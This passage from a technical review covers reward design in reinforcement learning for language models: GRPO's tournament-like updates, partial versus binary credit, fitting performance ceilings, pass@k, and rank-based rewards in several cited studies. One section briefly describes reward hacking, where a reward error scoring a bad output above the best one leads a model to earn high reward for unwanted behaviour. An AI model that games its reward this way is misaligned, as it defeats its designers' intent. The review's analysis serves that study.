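Average reward also stops working as a goal, since every policy has the same average, but GRPO's updates are not zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains what GRPO optimizes instead. When rewards depend on the whole group, an output affects the average through its own reward and the other outputs' rewards. The true gradient of the average reward gives both effects a weight of 1. GRPO gives the effect on the others a weight of −1/(G −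 1), where G is the group size, because an output that lowers the others' rewards also lowers the average against which GRPO compares it.

With a fixed total reward, whatever one output gains the others lose. An output's effect on its own reward and its effect on the others' rewards cancel in the true gradient, but in GRPO they add up to 1 + 1/(G − 1) = G/(G − 1) times the effect on its own reward. For groups of eight, this factor is 8/7. Training therefore pushes each output to beat the others in a zero-sum tournament. Gao and colleagues call the extra factor harmless when the ranking reward is used alone. Combined with another reward, it would give the ranking too much weight, twice the intended amount in groups of two. Their analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but the standard deviation is the same in every winner-take-all group of a given size, so dividing by it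 only rescales the update.

An output's expected reward in this tournament depends on how it compares with the model's current outputs. Without ties, an output better than a share F of them beats seven others with probability F⁷. This probability is 0.8 percent for a median output, 48 percent for one at the 90th percentile and 93 percent for one at the 99th. If rewards are instead evenly spaced by rank, the expected reward is F. Winner-take-all therefore concentrates reward near the top, and an output must be better to win as the model improves.

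This also changes the choice between safe and risky programs. Suppose one risky program competes with seven safe ones and wins with probability q. The average reward is 1/8, so training makes risky programs more likely if q is above 1/8. If q is between 1/8 and about 0.26, the advantage reverses once risky programs are common, so the model should settle on a mixture. When rewards are evenly spaced by rank, the risky program comes first or last, and its expected reward exceeds the average of 1/2 only if q is above 1/2. The table compares the thresholds when the safe program passes 90 percent of its tests.

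| Reward | Risky programs do better when q is above |
|---|---|
| Binary | 0 |
| Winner-take-all, groups of eight | 1/8 at first, about 0.26 for a complete takeover |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 1/2 |
| Tiered, with a middle tier worth t | t |
| Pass-rate | 0.9 |

Among the partial-credit rewards in the table, winner-take-all is closest to the binary reward in its tolerance for risk, but it also gives credit when no program is correct.

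### Which reward errors do harm

Partial credit can also do harm without changing the best policy. Shang and colleagues, who proved that mediocre outputs can stall training, sort reward errors by their effect on learning. An error is any difference between the reward used in training and the true reward, which measures what the designer wants.

Some reward errors are harmless. If an output's mistaken reward is still below the model's average reward, training will usually make that output less likely. Errors on outputs that the model almost never produces also have little effect, even with the exact gradient over all possible outputs.

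One harmful reward error is scoring a bad output above the best one. This leads to reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward for something the designer did not want. A less obvious harmful error is giving a bad output a middling reward, which can stall training even though the best output still scores highest.

A reward error that gives a mediocre output too low a reward can speed up learning by steering the model away from that output.

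If full correctness is the true goal, the pass-rate reward makes an error on the six programs in the earlier example that earned partial credit. If the model's average reward on the problem were the group's mean, 0.3875, the credit for the two 20-percent programs would be harmless because they would still become less likely, but the programs at 40 percent and above would become more likely. More of these errors become harmless as the model improves, and once its average passes 0.9, even the 90-percent program becomes less likely. However, the model could get stuck before then. Li and colleagues found that the pass rate is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct, which increases this risk.

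Whether an error is harmful also depends on the true goal. If a program that passes 90 percent of its tests has real value, then the binary reward is the inaccurate one, though its error may be helpful.

The categories have only modest predictive power so far. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and adjusted the usual accuracy score to ignore some of the errors that should be harmless. The adjusted score usually predicted the gain in true quality better than the usual score did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

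### Three ways to move the ceiling

A smoother reward could change the ceiling by changing the best policy, as with the safe and risky programs. In that case, with more training, the model gets better at collecting partial credit while its rate of full success stalls or falls. Switching to a binary reward should reverse this if the model still produces some perfect programs.

Partial credit could also help the model reach outputs it would otherwise never find. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, the binary reward gives it nothing to learn from, however long training lasts. Partial credit may lead it to simpler successes that make the full solution possible. Once correct outputs appear, training could switch to a binary reward without losing the gain. If the initial chance is tiny but not zero, both rewards may have the same ceiling in the strict sense, but no practical training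 run would show this.

The third possibility is an early loss of diversity, in which training eliminates approaches that might have worked later. In Shang and colleagues' stalling proof, the best output becomes steadily rarer, so a late switch to a binary reward would help little. A loss of diversity should lower pass@k for large k before it lowers pass@1. In each of Li and colleagues' four code-generation comparisons, pass@16 was about two points lower with the pass-rate reward than with the binary reward, which is consistent with lost diversity but does not prove it.

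Sparse rewards can reduce diversity too, since a model that finds one winning approach may stop trying others. A bonus for variety can counter this, but GRPO can weaken its effect. Gao and colleagues trained a model on open-ended requests, multiplying each answer's quality score by a factor that grew with its distance from the other answer in its group. With two answers per group, GRPO treated two different good answers the same as two copies of one good answer. The number of distinct answers in ten attempts fell from 4.33 to 2.65, while the quality of the first answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04. Crediting each answer instead with what it added to the group's total reward produced 4.56 distinct answers and a first-answer quality of 8.51. Larger groups narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

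## How a performance ceiling is measured

The estimated ceiling depends on the kind of curve researchers fit to a training run and on the score they plot. Pass@1 and pass@k often lead to different estimates.

### A curve with a plateau

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the score during training by the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

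C is the compute spent so far, measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), and R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. As C grows, C_mid/C shrinks towards zero and the score approaches A, the ceiling. With C on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

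Suppose two runs start from R₀ = 0.20. Run one learns fast, with A = 0.60, B = 2 and C_mid = 1. Run two learns slowly but has a higher ceiling, with A = 0.70, B = 1 and C_mid = 5.

| Compute C | Run one | Run two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

At C = 10, run one leads by six points and has almost stopped improving. The curves cross near C = 20. A researcher who stopped both runs at C = 10 would pick the method with the lower ceiling.

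Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern when they increased the batch size, the amount of data behind each update, from 768 to 2,048. Learning slowed, with C_mid rising from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours, but the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645.

Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The first comparisons ran for about 4,000 GPU-hours each, later ones for 16,000, and the longest run for 100,000. They measured average accuracy on 1,000 problems kept out of training. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because accuracy rises too abruptly then to follow a sigmoid. Accuracy in the second half of the run stayed close to the predicted curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645.

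The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the type of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data and 0.74 when the fit excluded the first 5,000 GPU-hours.

### What moved the ceiling

Several changes to the training method moved A by more than the margin of error, which Khatri and colleagues put at 0.02.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
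|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Output limit raised from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout in place of the 8-billion-parameter model) | 0.610 | 0.710 |

Replacing DAPO's loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling. Other choices mostly changed B and C_mid. These included how to average the loss over tokens and whether to divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, the whole batch's, or neither.

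Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per test. Every version had a ceiling within the 0.02 margin, even the one without the precise arithmetic that had added nine points earlier. A ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and the effect of one component can vanish when the others change.

None of the changes that moved the ceiling changed the shape of the reward. Correct outputs earned +1 and incorrect ones −1, which is equivalent to a binary reward once the advantages are normalized. The only exception to this scheme was a penalty that reduced the reward for a correct output as it neared the length limit, so that a correct answer of 13,000 tokens earned 0.5. Any effect of this penalty on the ceiling was within the margin of error. Khatri and colleagues leave denser rewards to future work, so their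 finding that many details affect only speed is not evidence for or against partial credit raising the ceiling.

### When the plateau is out of reach

Most researchers cannot afford 100,000 GPU-hours. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to solve chess puzzles and found that most of their runs covered only the part of the curve before the plateau. They could not estimate A reliably from such runs, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

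R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the rate of improvement and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. This log-linear law has no ceiling.

The two laws are hard to tell apart over a short range. A line that touches run two's curve at C = 5 stays within 0.4 points of it from C = 2.5 to C = 10. At C = 100, however, the line gives 0.82 and the curve gives 0.68. Near C = 400 the line passes 1, which is impossible for an accuracy.

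Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both laws on two training runs of Qwen3-14B-Base. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and stayed closer to the sigmoid on several benchmarks. The coding problems had a pass-rate reward, which gives partial credit, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of partial credit because the two runs also used different problems.

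The fitted ceilings were unreliable. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the mixed run scored 36.7 percent after 200 steps. The sigmoid put its ceiling at 48.5 percent, about 12 points higher, with compute measured in GPU-hours, but at 38.0 percent, about one point higher, with compute measured in training steps. For the mathematics run, which scored 35.3 percent, the estimated ceiling was 100 percent, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such values as long-run ceilings. They also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both laws are accurate over a short enough stretch of a run, so a good fit to the observed scores cannot show which law will hold later.

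The two laws may not be universal. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in Craftax, a game environment, the best score achievable with a given amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training.

### Why pass@1 and pass@k disagree

Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 percent, but with 256 attempts per problem it would almost certainly solve them all. If training then makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, pass@1 rises to 60 percent and pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 60. Both scores might stay there with further training, in which case the ceiling would be far above the starting score for pass@1 and far below it for pass@256.

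Pass@1 and pass@1,024 are sensitive to improvements on different problems. Raising the success rate on a problem from 10 to 90 percent adds 80 points to its pass@1 and practically nothing to its pass@1,024. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 percent adds one point to pass@1 but raises pass@1,024 from about 10 percent to nearly 100. Cheng and colleagues show that pass@k for large k depends mainly on problems with a success rate of around 1/k. Their results after mathematics training include all four combinations of the two scores rising or falling.

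| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1,024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, CodeContests (contest programming) | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |

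The changes in pass@1,024 on AIME are weak evidence because each test has only 30 questions. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two questions, one of which the original model had answered correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once.

Pass@1 (single-attempt accuracy) and pass@64 can also level off at different times. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), pass@64 rose by 5.1 points over a full training run, and 4.3 of those points came in the first 20 steps. Pass@1 was still rising at step 100. A curve fitted to pass@64 would have suggested a plateau long before pass@1 reached one.

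Lucky guesses distort pass@k as well. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing gives a pass@16 of 99 percent.

### Does training go beyond the starting model?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, the starting model's pass@k for large k is a rough upper limit on the trained model's pass@1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for roughly this view. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

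Guessing does not seem to explain the result. It is nearly impossible for a program to pass every test by luck, and for mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand. On one benchmark, each model had 25 problems that it solved at least once but less than 5 percent of the time. The starting model reached a correct answer through valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25.

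Another 2025 paper, *ProRL*, argued the opposite, based on training a small model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* claims that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

No finite experiment can settle the question in the strictest sense. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so even a poor model would eventually produce a correct answer with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues make this point and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, so the dispute is about what a model can achieve within a given number of attempts.

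Within such budgets, the evidence is mixed. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to translate descriptions of programs into formal specifications, reports a clear case of expansion. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3 percent of the test problems after reinforcement learning and 85.7 percent before it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it might shrink further with more attempts.

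Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found very little expansion in 20 published models that already reasoned at length before this training. Yang measured how well each trained model did on problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted how well the starting model did on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. This net gain never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5 percent of these results held up.

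Yang also found that the limit on output length can create a false gain. Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change in pass@1 came from how often the models finished their answers within the limit. On problems where training had helped under the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 0.68, while the starting models scored 0.44 under that limit but 0.80 with 64,000 tokens.

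The results are partly consistent if the outcome depends on how often the starting model succeeds. Cheng and colleagues saw large gains in pass@k mainly where the starting model solved few problems even with many attempts. In the chess experiments, pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. But on the hardest puzzles, training sometimes led the model to produce correct moves that had been almost absent, and it also reinforced some wrong ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the starting model solves only occasionally, where training makes the model settle on one approach and stop using others that worked.

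A binary reward has nothing to reinforce on problems where the model produces no correct output, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also points out. Tasks that the model almost never solves at first, such as those in the DELTA experiments, are therefore a good place to test whether partial credit raises the ceiling.

### Four kinds of error

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits a model's errors according to what would fix them. The split uses majority voting, in which the model answers a question k times and submits its most common answer. The accuracy of that answer is maj@k. It also uses temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. For k = 16,

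1 − pass@1 at temperature 1.0 = (pass@1 at 0.6 − pass@1 at 1.0) + (maj@16 − pass@1) + (pass@16 − maj@16) + (1 − pass@16)

where all the terms in the last three brackets use temperature 0.6. Everything on the right cancels except 1 and pass@1 at temperature 1.0, so the four parts always add up to the total error.

Fan measured them before and after 150 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, using 500 mathematics problems.

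| What would remove the error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A lower temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Majority voting | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Picking out a correct answer that lost the vote | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| New solutions, since all 16 answers were wrong | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total error | 61.2% | 48.6% |

Training raised accuracy at temperature 1.0 by 12.6 points. But lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the untrained model's accuracy by 12.7 points, and when both models ran at 0.6, the trained one was only 4.2 points ahead. Errors that voting could not fix increased slightly, and the share of problems with no correct answer in 16 attempts did not change. These figures come from one short run, and more attempts might solve some of the problems that had no correct answer in 16.

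Fan attributes the pattern to the training objective itself. If q(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a to a question, then

pass@1 = ½ · Brier score + ½ · Σ q(a)²

The Brier score measures how well the model's probabilities match the truth. The sum of the squared probabilities of the model's possible answers is the probability that two independent attempts agree. This sum rises as the model becomes more consistent, whether or not its most likely answer is correct.

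Suppose a model cannot distinguish two types of problem, and 70 percent of the problems have answer A while the rest have answer B. If the model always answers A, its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 70 percent. If it answers A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, its pass@1 falls to 58 percent but its pass@16 is nearly 100 percent. The best policy under a binary reward is to always answer A, so more training will lower pass@16 unless the model learns to tell the two types apart.

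Fan's remedy is a smoother reward, calculated as the binary reward minus the share of the group's other outputs that gave the same answer. Common wrong answers then earn less than rare ones, so even a group with no correct output can produce an update. Fan tested this reward only in simulations, not on a language model. In one simulation, it reached a pass@16 of 97.8 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for GRPO.

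### What a ceiling claim needs

To show that one reward has a higher ceiling than another, researchers need runs long enough to test the fitted curve. Khatri and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 16,000 to check the prediction. The runs must also stay stable, because a run that collapses has no plateau to estimate. The GRPO baseline in that study broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many outputs hit the length limit.

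Each reward also needs several runs with different random seeds. Three runs of Khatri and colleagues' final recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, and they based their 0.02 margin on this variation. A less stable recipe could easily vary more.

The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. The arithmetic fix added nine points in one recipe, so a new reward that made the model less sensitive to rounding errors could appear to raise the ceiling. DAPO's loss function depends heavily on its clipping threshold, and a carefully tuned version came close to the ceiling of the newer method it was compared with. The comparison should also count all the compute each method uses, including any for scoring separate steps.

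Finally, both curves must plot the real goal, such as fully correct answers to new problems. A pass-rate reward, which is the share of tests a program passes, can level off at a high average while few programs pass every test. Accuracy on problems like those in training is not always enough either, since in Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs it kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. Yang recommends comparing a trained model with its starting model at an output limit no lower than the one used in training, so that finishing sooner is not mistaken for better reasoning.

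## Experiments that reward only the top-ranked output

Few experiments compare a winner-take-all reward directly with a graded one. Lin and colleagues made the fullest comparison, training two models on programming contests. Other researchers base rewards on rank without treating the top output specially, or change the training objective so that only the best of several attempts counts.

### Twelve contests without a known best answer

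Lin and colleagues took 12 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, which score programs on how well they approximately solve problems that are too hard to solve exactly. In one of them, 300 points drift across a surface, and the program must join them into 10 clusters of 30 while keeping the total length of the joins low. The length of each join is the distance between its two points at the moment the program joins them.

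The model wrote 16 programs for each prompt, and an evaluator ran all of them on the same ten hidden test cases. The training method has to turn the resulting 160 scores into 16 advantages, one per program. The simplest way is to average each program's ten scores and apply GRPO to the averages. Lin and colleagues identify two problems with this.

They call the first problem "scale dominance". Scores may range over thousands of points on one test case and tens on another, often just because one input is larger. If a program gains 20 points on each of nine cases and loses 2,000 on the tenth, its average falls by 182 points. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not correct this, because it happens after the scores are averaged.

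The second problem is frequency dominance, where a common mediocre approach outweighs a rare better one. Suppose the best of 16 programs scores 100, ten variants of one standard method score 80 and five poor programs score 20. The mean is 62.5, so the best program is 37.5 points above it, while the ten variants are each 17.5 points above it, or 175 together. Training therefore reinforces the standard method 4.7 times as much in total as the best program.

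### A reward weighted towards the winner

The remedy, called RiVER, ranks the 16 programs separately on each test case. This removes scale dominance, since only the order of the scores matters. In a group of G programs, a program with rank r on a test case earns

- −1 if it crashes, runs out of time or gives an invalid answer
- 1 if it is valid and ranks first
- clip((G − 1 − r)/(G − 3), 0, 1) − 0.5 if it is valid and ranks lower

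The clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. With 16 programs, second place gets 0.5, each further place gets about 0.08 less, and the last two places both get −0.5. A program's advantage is its average over the ten test cases, without subtracting the group's mean or dividing by its standard deviation. So if half the programs fail on every case, even the worst working program gets a slightly positive advantage.

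Tied programs each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Two programs that tie for first place both have rank 1.5 and earn 0.5, so if the top program has a duplicate, neither copy gets the winner's bonus.

In the example with ten variants of a standard method, this reward gives the best program 1 and each variant about 0.15, if all the test cases turn out the same way. Together, the variants get 1.5 times the best program's push, compared with 2.7 times under evenly spaced ranks and 4.7 times under raw scores. The reward therefore reduces frequency dominance but doesn't eliminate it, as winner-take-all does by pushing all ten variants down.

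### Six rewards compared

Lin and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B-0414, with six reward designs. Three of the designs start from the average raw score, and the other three compare programs on each test case before averaging. The main test was ALE-Bench, which uses other contests from the same series and gives a rating like those of human contestants. Lin and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of ordinary programming problems, LiveCodeBench v5, LiveCodeBench v6 and USACO, where a program must pass every test. The last two columns of the table show the average accuracy on these three sets.

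| Reward in training | Contest rating, Qwen | Contest rating, GLM | Pass/fail accuracy, Qwen | Pass/fail accuracy, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 845 | 805 | 48.6% | 42.8% |
| Raw scores | 903 | 886 | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| Raw scores, risk-sensitive | 904 | 916 | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Raw scores, winner-take-all | 926 | 915 | 48.4% | 45.0% |
| Scores normalized per test case | 935 | 929 | 48.2% | 44.7% |
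| Evenly spaced ranks per test case | 960 | 931 | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| Winner-heavy ranks per test case (RiVER) | 987 | 962 | 51.0% | 46.2% |

The winner-heavy reward did best in every column. The ratings are still modest by human standards. Qwen3-8B started ahead of 13.6 percent of human contestants and finished ahead of 22.5 percent.

The cleanest comparison of sparse and graded rewards is between winner-take-all and raw scores, because both use the same averaged scores and differ only in shape. Winner-take-all, the sparse reward, finished 23 points higher for Qwen and 29 points higher for GLM. However, the scores were poorly calibrated. Winner-take-all is partly protected from the scale problem because it ignores the size of the differences between programs, but the test cases with the largest scores can still decide which program wins.

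Evenly spaced ranks beat winner-take-all by 34 and 16 points, but this does not show that partial credit for the losers helps, because the ranks were calculated on each test case while the winner was chosen on the average raw score. Comparing programs case by case helps by itself, since normalizing the scores per test case added 32 and 43 points to the raw-score result without using ranks.

No experiment tested winner-take-all on each test case. That reward would be only partly sparse, because a program that won three of the ten cases would earn 0.3. Without that experiment, the results cannot show whether the graded part of the winner-heavy reward is necessary. They do support giving the winner extra weight, which improved on evenly spaced ranks by 27 and 31 points. Switching from raw scores to winner-take-all produced a similar gain.

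Lin and colleagues conclude that training on raw scores does not transfer to ordinary programming problems. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, as every reward except the winner-heavy one left average accuracy within half a point of the starting model. The GLM results fit it less well, because all six rewards raised the average, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. Winner-take-all did about as well as raw scores on GLM. Its advantage in the contests did not carry over to pass/fail problems for either model.

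Lin and colleagues average their accuracy figures over three runs but do not say whether they trained each model three times or trained it once and tested it three times. If they trained each model only once, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The study also doesn't distinguish a higher ceiling from faster learning, because it has no fitted curves. The closest evidence is a running record of the best program found on each of the 12 training problems. On eight of them, the winner-heavy reward led either to a better program or to an equally good one sooner, so that count combines the two effects. On the problem with the drifting points, the starting model grouped points mostly by their order in the input. After training on either raw scores or winner-heavy ranks, the model grouped nearby points instead. The raw-score program chose the points closest to a fixed starting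 point, whereas the winner-heavy program kept adding the point closest to any member of the cluster, which made the clusters more compact. Both programs joined all the points at time zero, so neither used their movement.

### Credit for a correct first item

A reward can also concentrate on the top positions within a single output. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, trained models to recommend short videos. The model receives a user's viewing history and a list of candidate videos, all written as short codes. It must explain its reasoning and list ten candidates in order. The right answer is the only candidate that the user watched at length, liked, shared or followed up on.

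The binary reward is 1 if the right video comes first in the model's list and 0 otherwise. The graded reward also gives credit for second to fifth place:

reward = 1/log₂(1 + r) for r = 1 to 5, and 0 for any lower place

The five places in the list earn 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. "Top" here means first in the model's own list, not best in the group. Several lists in a group can earn 1, and often none does, so the binary reward can give every list in a group the same score, which winner-take-all cannot do.

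Tang and colleagues first trained the models to imitate a stronger model's answers. They then ran 100 GRPO updates with groups of eight, varying only the reward. They tested the trained models on 400 new users, each with 30 candidates, and scored the lists with the same formula as the graded reward.

| Model | After imitation | Binary reward | Graded reward | Graded minus binary (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
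| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.231 | −0.002 (−0.022 to 0.018) |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.277 | 0.045 (0.013 to 0.077) |

The graded reward was clearly better for the larger model and made no difference to the smaller one. Uniform groups alone do not explain this difference, because the binary reward was about equally sparse for both models at the start. In a separate experiment on the same training prompts, Tang and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from each model after imitation. For both models, the right video came first at least once on about 32 percent of prompts, so roughly two-thirds of groups had no success.

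In this task, partial credit is compatible with the binary goal of putting the right video first. If the model assigns a probability to each candidate, listing them in descending order of probability maximizes the expected graded reward and also gives the best chance of a correct first item. The binary reward ignores the order of the other nine items, which is a disadvantage on a test that counts the first five. The graded reward also led to a higher share of lists that included the right video anywhere, at 64.0 percent against 57.3 percent, but that measure gives credit for near misses too. None of these measures isolates how often the first item was right.

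The graded reward's lead appeared late in training, which is another reason for caution. On the development data, which Tang and colleagues used to choose the checkpoint for testing, the two rewards were about level for the larger model through the first 80 updates. At the last checkpoint, the graded run rose from 0.248 to 0.301, while the binary run fell from 0.259 to 0.251. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of test users but not for variation between training runs, so a second run might not show the same jump. The graded run was also still improving when it stopped, so its final score is weak evidence of its ceiling.

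### Ranks in place of scores

For summaries, conversation and creative writing, the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. The labels teach the model which answer is better more directly than how much better it is. Three groups of researchers have therefore used only the order of the model's scores. Every place in the ranking still earns a different reward, so their experiments test the calibration of the scores more than the effect of sparse rewards.

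Replacing raw scores with ranks can even reduce the best answer's advantage. Under GRPO, an answer that is far better than the other seven in its group gets an advantage of up to +2.65 from raw scores, but only +1.53 from evenly spaced ranks.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, assign the advantages directly:

A_i = 2 − 4(rank_i − 1)/(G − 1)

Choi and colleagues rank the answers in each group, giving the best +2, the worst −2 and the rest evenly spaced rewards in between. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO on summaries and conversation, using three sizes of Qwen3 and groups of eight answers. Their method reached GRPO's best validation score in about half as many steps. When GPT-5 compared the checkpoints from that point with GRPO's final models, the earlier checkpoints won 50 to 53 percent of the time. At the end of training, the ranked method won 49 to 59 percent of comparisons,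 depending on the model, task and sampling temperature.

These results are better evidence of faster learning than of a higher ceiling, and the faster learning may come partly from larger advantages. The average squared advantage is 1 in GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) in the ranked method, or 1.71 for groups of eight. At that group size, the ranked method is equivalent to running GRPO on evenly spaced ranks and multiplying every advantage by 1.31. Choi and colleagues connect the faster learning to larger gradients, and note that the model also moves away from its starting point faster. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by the same factor would show how much the ranking contributes.

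In a cleaner test, *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on writing tasks using either an existing reward model's scores or evenly spaced ranks based on the same reward model. On WritingBench, which tests writing in several fields, ranks raised the score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. A third version scored 81.3, but it used a new reward model that reads several answers together and ranks them. Most of that improvement therefore came with the new reward model, not from replacing scores with ranks.

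For mathematics and logic, Niu and colleagues add a rank bonus to the binary reward:

reward = correctness + 0.1 · tanh(G/rank − 1)

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off near 1. In a group of eight, the first three places get bonuses of 0.100, 0.100 and 0.093, fourth place gets 0.076 and last place gets nothing. The bonus therefore hardly distinguishes the best answers from one another and mostly marks down the worst. It is mainly useful for creating differences within groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In one GRPO run, the share of groups with both correct and wrong answers fell below 40 percent late in training.

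With this bonus, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4 percent on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4 percent under GRPO. On two sets of logic puzzles, it averaged 24.8 percent against 12.5 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus, because the method also ranks shorter correct answers higher, uses a separate ranking model and limits how negative a correct answer's advantage can be.

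The third method, from *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses a reward model that writes out a comparison of two answers before choosing one. Such models are good at choosing between answers, but their score is usually the probability of the word that names the preferred answer. After a written argument, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it barely reflects how much better the answer is. *RRC* instead compares each answer with the other seven in its group and rewards it in proportion to its wins. In a second version, each answer is compared with eight fixed answers from a reference model.

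If the judge is consistent, counting wins within a group gives evenly spaced ranks, and the total number of wins stays the same as the model improves. Wins against fixed opponents can rise for the whole group, so they also measure progress. But once every answer beats every opponent, all the answers get the same reward and training on that prompt stops.

With a judge of 8 billion parameters, the probability-based reward led to a score of 35.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model compares chat answers. Rewarding wins within the group led to 38.7 percent, and rewarding wins against fixed opponents led to 39.4 percent. Asking the judge eight times per comparison and taking the majority raised the score with fixed opponents to 41.3 percent. The higher-scoring rewards have a different shape, but they also contain more information. The probability-based reward compares each answer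 with one reference answer, while the other two use seven or eight opponents, and the majority vote multiplies the number of judgments by eight.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their theory supports a higher performance ceiling, but they don't prove this. One of their proofs shows that a reward proportional to true quality gives the same GRPO advantages as true quality. The others deal with inconsistent rankings and the stability of fixed opponents. If anything, the first proof is a reason to keep reliable scores, since evenly spaced ranks are proportional to quality only when the answers are evenly spaced in quality. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and selected the one with the best validation score, so the results are scores from finite runs.

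### Training for the best of several attempts

Winner-take-all is only a rough way to train a model for its best attempt. A more exact way is to maximize the expected value of the highest reward among k outputs. The leave-one-out method gives the advantages for this objective:

A_i = (highest reward in the group) − (highest reward among the other outputs)

The top-ranked output gets a reward equal to its lead over the runner-up, and every other output gets zero. Among the eight programs that passed between 0 and 90 percent of their tests, the best passed 90 percent and the second best 80 percent, so the best gets a reward of 0.10. Under winner-take-all, the best program's advantage would not depend on the size of its lead.

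With a binary reward, maximizing the best of k means maximizing pass@k. If the success rate on a problem is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

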